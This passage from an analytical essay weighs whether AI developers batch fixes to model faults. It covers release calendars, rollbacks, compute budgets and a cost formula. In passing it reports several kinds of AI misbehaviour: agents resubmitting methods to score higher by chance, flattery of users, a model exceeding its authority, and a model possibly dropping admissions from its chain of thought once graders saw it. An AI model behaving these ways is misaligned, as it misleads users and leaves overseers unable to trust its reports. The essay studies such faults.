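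The cost of the search affects batching less than its size suggests, because a developer that looks for a separate fix for each fault pays for every search whether it releases the fixes together or one at a time. Batched fixes share only the final run and the final test, which cost about $5,200 here. At the invented rates used earlier (4 faults a month, each doing $250,000 of harm a month), the best interval between corrections would be about three days. Batching makes sense only when the shared cost is large, and the largest shared cost in this example is checking the finished model.

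These figures also leave out the work of finding the cause and judging whether the fix worked. Chen and colleagues started with faults that had public benchmarks. Finding a cause can take months, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. Checking a fix can be difficult even with a benchmark. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, the team flagged 39 for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that where neither people nor agents can judge the results reliably, automated research could produce a convincing fix with an error that nobody notices.

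### Faults that may need a repeated run

Repeating a training run makes the most sense for faults that a developer can't measure. A short corrective run needs examples of the right behavior or a reliable way to score it, and a test to show that it worked. If graders saw a model's chain of thought during training, the model may have stopped writing some admissions. A developer has no test for this, but returning to an earlier checkpoint would remove the damage without measuring it. The argument is sound, but no published experiment has tested it. OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant couldn't test it because there was no visible damage to repair.

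A fault may also take more training to fix if it helps the model score well in RL. A short run that penalized GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority might also have weakened its useful persistence, as the best-scoring safety fixes for GLM-4-32B made it refuse harmless requests. Repeating the RL with better rewards could teach the model from the start to persist only within its authority. OpenAI's plan to go back to the base model fits this explanation, but the company hasn't published a comparison with a shorter correction.

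The evidence that long RL makes habits harder to remove in general is even weaker. The experiments on emergent misalignment and the ten faults don't test this, because their models hadn't learned the faults in long RL runs. DeepSeek started again from the base model to correct R1-Zero, but didn't report trying a short fix first. To settle the question, someone would have to take a model that learned a known fault in a large RL run, correct one copy with a short run and another by repeating the RL, and compare the two on tests that neither was trained on. No developer appears to have published such an experiment.

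## How often developers have released and corrected models since 2023

Release dates are a less direct test of the batching argument. If rising costs were already making developers save up their fixes, the gaps between releases should have grown since late 2024, and each release should include more fixes. The gaps have shrunk at OpenAI and Anthropic. The fixes are harder to count because the companies rarely list them. In August 2024, OpenAI described an update to GPT-4o as "bug fixes and performance improvements" and explained that measuring changes in a model's behavior was still a research problem.

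### The release calendar

The table lists general-purpose models that each company presented as its most capable, or as its best for some broad kind of work. It leaves out smaller models, coding-only models and updates that kept the old name. Most of the recent dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
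| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar 14), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | Claude (Mar 14), Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (Sep 12) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar 4), Sonnet 3.5 (Jun 20), Sonnet 3.6 (Oct 22) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Sonnet 3.7 (Feb 24), Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) |
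| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 24), GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (spring), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) |

The date given for GPT-5.5 is the publication date of MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so they count once.

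The next table gives the median number of days between consecutive releases, with each gap assigned to the year it ended. Opus 4.8 came out between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, and its exact date doesn't affect the median.

| Gaps ending in | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 189 days (3 gaps) | 119 days (5 gaps) |
| 2025 | 97 days (5 gaps) | 75 days (5 gaps) |
| 2026 | 75 days (5 gaps) | 70 days (6 gaps) |

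The medians are rough because they rest on so few gaps, and they depend on what counts as a release. Adding GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, would lower OpenAI's 2026 median to 56 days. Counting models of every size would make Anthropic look much faster still, since it launched six models between July 24 and November 9, 2026, with a median gap of 21 days.

How developers name their models affects the count of releases even more. OpenAI updated GPT-4o at least six times between August 2024 and April 2025 without changing its name, while later models got a new number every month or two. Anthropic launched one model as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) refers to it as Sonnet 3.6. Part of the apparent speed-up could therefore come from a change in naming. If updates under an old name count as releases, OpenAI's median gap between releases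 is about 80 days for 2023–2024 and about five weeks for 2025–2026. The first figure is probably too high, because OpenAI's notes begin in July 2024 and miss earlier updates to GPT-4. The evidence that gaps shrank is therefore weaker when these updates are included, but the gaps still didn't lengthen.

Google's releases offer a small check on whether post-training costs determine how quickly developers release new models. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google spent less than 5 percent as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pre-training it. If post-training costs set the pace, Google should have been among the quickest to release a successor. It took about eight months, from March to November 2025, to follow Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3, although it updated the older model in between.

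### Several releases from one base model

RL can shorten the gaps between releases because a developer can run more or better RL on a base model it already has and sell the result as a new product. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o's base model, using it for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If they are right, the five models in the table from o1-preview to GPT-5.2 (not counting GPT-4.5) came from a base model that OpenAI had finished by May 2024.

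Analysts made this claim, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed it. It fits the perplexity scores OpenAI later published, which show that its base models barely improved until GPT-5.3. But those scores would look much the same if OpenAI had trained a new base model that was no better than the old one.

The base model may also have changed a good deal along the way. In January 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI refreshes its models' knowledge through mid-training, or continued pre-training. They expect OpenAI to use 5 to 10 trillion tokens for this, compared with the trillion Meta used for a recent model. That would be between a third and two thirds of the tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so a release on an old base model may still take a lot of compute.

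If the claim is correct, OpenAI introduced a new base model roughly once a year: GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and perhaps GPT-5.3 in early 2026. Base models stayed 10 to 14 months apart, while the time between releases fell by more than half.

The saving from reuse depends on the post-training ratio. Suppose a base model costs B and each round of post-training costs rB. Five releases on the same base cost

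B + 5rB

compared with 5B + 5rB if each has its own. At r = 0.1, reuse cuts the cost from 5.5B to 1.5B, or by 73 percent. At r = 1, it cuts the cost from 10B to 6B, or by only 40 percent, and each further release costs as much as another base model. Reuse would have favored frequent releases most strongly in 2024 and early 2025, when RL was still cheap. The 2026 gaps show no sign yet that this advantage has run out.

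Developers can also reuse much of the RL material. Many of the tasks run in copies of real websites, which Kourabi and Patel say cost about $20,000 each. They report that OpenAI has bought hundreds to train its ChatGPT agent. Developers buy each copy once and can reuse it for later models. They also feed rollouts from earlier runs into mid-training, which saves work but can pass on faults, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

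### Corrections between releases

Frequent releases don't necessarily mean frequent deep corrections. OpenAI's release notes also record changes to models already in service, the best-known of which concerns sycophancy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to save memories at better moments, solve more problems in science and mathematics, and guide conversations more actively. The new version agreed with users far too readily, so OpenAI restored the previous version four days later.

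The rollback needed no training, since OpenAI still had the old weights. It was quick, but it also removed the update's improvements. OpenAI would have to train the model again to restore them without the flattery, and it wrote that it was working on further improvements.

The table lists this correction and later ones from the notes. The last entry comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's notes.

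| Date | Model | What OpenAI wanted to fix | How it did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 29, 2025 | GPT-4o | Excessive agreement with users | Restored the old version |
| May 12, 2025 | GPT-4o | Unreliable use of the image tool | Changed the instructions |
| June 6, 2025 | o4-mini | More flagged content after an update | Restored the old version |
| Oct 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Responses to people in distress | Training |
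| Jan 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | A personality that wasn't conversational enough | Changed the instructions |
| Feb 4, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | An accidental cut in thinking time | Restored a setting |
| Feb 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Tone and unclear advice | Probably training |
| Mar 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Not stated |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Long answers with too many bullet points | Probably training |
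| Oct 29, 2026 | GPT-6 in ChatGPT | Flattery and wordiness | Not stated |

OpenAI mentions training only for the October 2025 update. The February and May 2026 updates probably also changed the weights, because they applied to the API, where outside developers write their own instructions. That makes between one and five deep corrections in 18 months. The list leaves out the goblin instruction in Codex and any changes OpenAI may have made without announcing them.

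The October 2025 correction came 57 days after GPT-5's launch and 40 days before GPT-5.1. OpenAI had been routing conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models. It then trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to handle such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. OpenAI relied on routing alone for weeks at most, and it retrained the existing model without waiting for the next numbered one. The March 2026 update came sooner, 13 days after GPT-5.3 Instant.

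All the confirmed or probable training in the table was on Instant models, which have presumably had less RL. GPT-5.2 Thinking got only a changed setting. This pattern would make sense if heavy RL made corrections so expensive that OpenAI held them for the next release. But OpenAI may also have corrected Instant models more because they handle much of ChatGPT's everyday conversation, where faults of tone are most annoying, and because a short answer is much cheaper to test than a long agent task. OpenAI had also deployed a new version of o4-mini, a reasoning model, less than two months after the model's launch, to improve the length of its responses. It withdrew that version within a week because its monitoring tools flagged more of the content, so the obstacle in that case was a side effect of the update.

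The October 2026 update applied to free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that ChatGPT switches to when they reach their message limit, and their main GPT-6 model stayed the same. OpenAI didn't say why. The main model might have been too expensive to retrain, less prone to flattery or due for a later update.

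Anthropic seems to rely more on new models. Its notes from July to November 2026 list six launches but apparently no retraining of a model already on sale. If someone had found a fault in Fable 5.1 at a random time between its launch and Fable 5.2's, they would have waited about five weeks on average for the new model.

Customers have reason to want stable models, because frequent replacement makes work for everyone who builds on them. Anthropic warns that code written for Sonnet 5 can break on Sonnet 5.5 in five ways, including changes to how a program turns off the model's reasoning. Developers' compute budgets do not include customers' work in adapting to a new model.

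A fix released in a new model also reaches only the customers who switch to it. Anthropic kept Opus 4.1 available for exactly a year and scheduled Sonnet 4.5's retirement for 14 months after its launch. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 but left it in the API. The release date of a new model is therefore the earliest a customer could get its fixes, and many will have used the faulty model for longer.

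### Faults that came back

Flattery is the clearest example of a fault that a developer was still correcting after several releases. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update over it in April 2025, and 18 months later it was still trying to reduce overly flattering language in GPT-6. Wordiness followed a similar course. OpenAI tried to change the length of o4-mini's responses in June 2025, shortened GPT-5.5 Instant's in May 2026 and tried again to make responses more concise with GPT-6 that October. It was still working on both faults after releasing five new flagship models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The notes don't give rates, so it's unclear whether the faults went away and returned or were there all along.

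Other faults did not reappear in the notes. OpenAI mentions distress training and teaser phrases only once each, but the lack of later mentions is weak evidence that the fixes lasted.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on a model's tests, with its releases, but its launch statements mostly give overall comparisons. Sonnet 5 showed a lower overall rate of undesirable behavior than Sonnet 4.6. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 did as well as recent versions or better on most alignment measures, which implies that it did worse on at least one. The average can fall while a particular fault persists. The error that exposed Claude's reasoning to graders affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and then Mythos Preview, and an average rate of bad behavior would not have revealed it.

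A new model can correct old faults, but it may also inherit some of them and add others. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests. Counting releases therefore overstates how often users get a lasting correction.

### A corrective run in the research budget

Developers spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, which makes an extra run easier to afford. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models those companies released. Because the spending comes before the release, they matched each spending period with models released a quarter later. The last two columns of the table compare that spending with our earlier estimates of the cost of repeating DeepSeek V3.2's post-training at the 10 percent threshold ($530,000) and of repeating Grok 4's RL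 if it took half of the GPU-hours ($245 million).

| Company and period | Research compute | Final runs | V3.2-sized repeat | Grok 4-sized repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.01% | 4.9% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024–Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.4% | 174% |
| Z.ai, H2 2024–H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.2% | 113% |

In 2024, OpenAI could have repeated all of that year's final runs for about a tenth of what it spent on the rest of its research compute. Repeating an RL run the size of Grok 4's every two months would have taken less than a third of its budget for the year. Corrections on that scale would have been expensive, but OpenAI could have paid for them by giving up experiments. The two smaller companies could not have paid for even one repeat of that size, though neither had an RL run that large to repeat.

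These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending. Experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

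A developer that can pay for a run may still find no processors available. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply is tight and that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 percent in 2026. Availability can matter much more than this price rise, which by the square-root formula lengthens the best interval between corrections by only 14 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had processors equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The complete fix estimated earlier, including its 150 trials and final test, takes 6,700 GPU-hours, or about 14 seconds of that capacity. Repeating RL training on the scale of Grok 4's would take three days of OpenAI's full capacity. But OpenAI can't stop serving customers for three days, and RL needs well-connected processors. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the repeat would take 51 days. If the next flagship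 model is already using the cluster, OpenAI must delay either that model or the correction.

CoreWeave, which rents out processors, said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, although it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Anthropic has agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent processors. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it had a strong incentive to use any spare processors to serve paying customers.

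A shortage of processors would delay large corrections far more than small ones, and the price per GPU-hour would understate its effect. OpenAI's notes do not mention a wait for processors for any of the corrections.

### Competition, revenue and testing

Competition may explain the pace of releases better than the cost of training does. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra came out, Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on a broad index at a lower price. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 and cut its price by 20 percent to match Anthropic's. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* also connects Anthropic's widening range of models with its planned share sale. Competition and a planned share sale give a company reasons to release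 a new model even if the previous one has no faults to fix.

Testing can also delay releases. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a limited group, about two months after GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it phased the release partly because its tests can't capture every way people might use a model. If testing lengthens later gaps between releases, developers could appear to be batching updates even if training cost nothing.

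Version numbers don't separate these influences. OpenAI used the number GPT-5.3 for a coding model in February 2026 and for an Instant model on March 3, then released GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used the number for a model's generation and names such as Sol and Terra for its size, but not every size gets every version. Sol and Terra both had a 6.1 version, while Astra went from 6 to 6.2.

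Growing revenue could hide the effect of rising correction costs by shortening the gaps between corrections more than those costs lengthen them. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Having more customers also raises h, the harm per fault in the batching formula.

The formula gives an idea of how hard. OpenAI's median gap fell from 189 days in 2023–2024 to about 76 in 2025–2026, or to 40 percent of its earlier length. Suppose OpenAI chose its release dates only to correct faults, and the cost of a correction (K) rose tenfold. Since the best interval is √(2K/(hλ)), the monthly harm from newly appearing faults (hλ) would have to rise

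10 ÷ 0.40² ≈ 63 times

for the gap to shrink that much. Such a rise is conceivable for a company growing this fast, but it is a lot to assume. It is more likely that corrections didn't become ten times as expensive, or that OpenAI sets its release dates mainly for other reasons.
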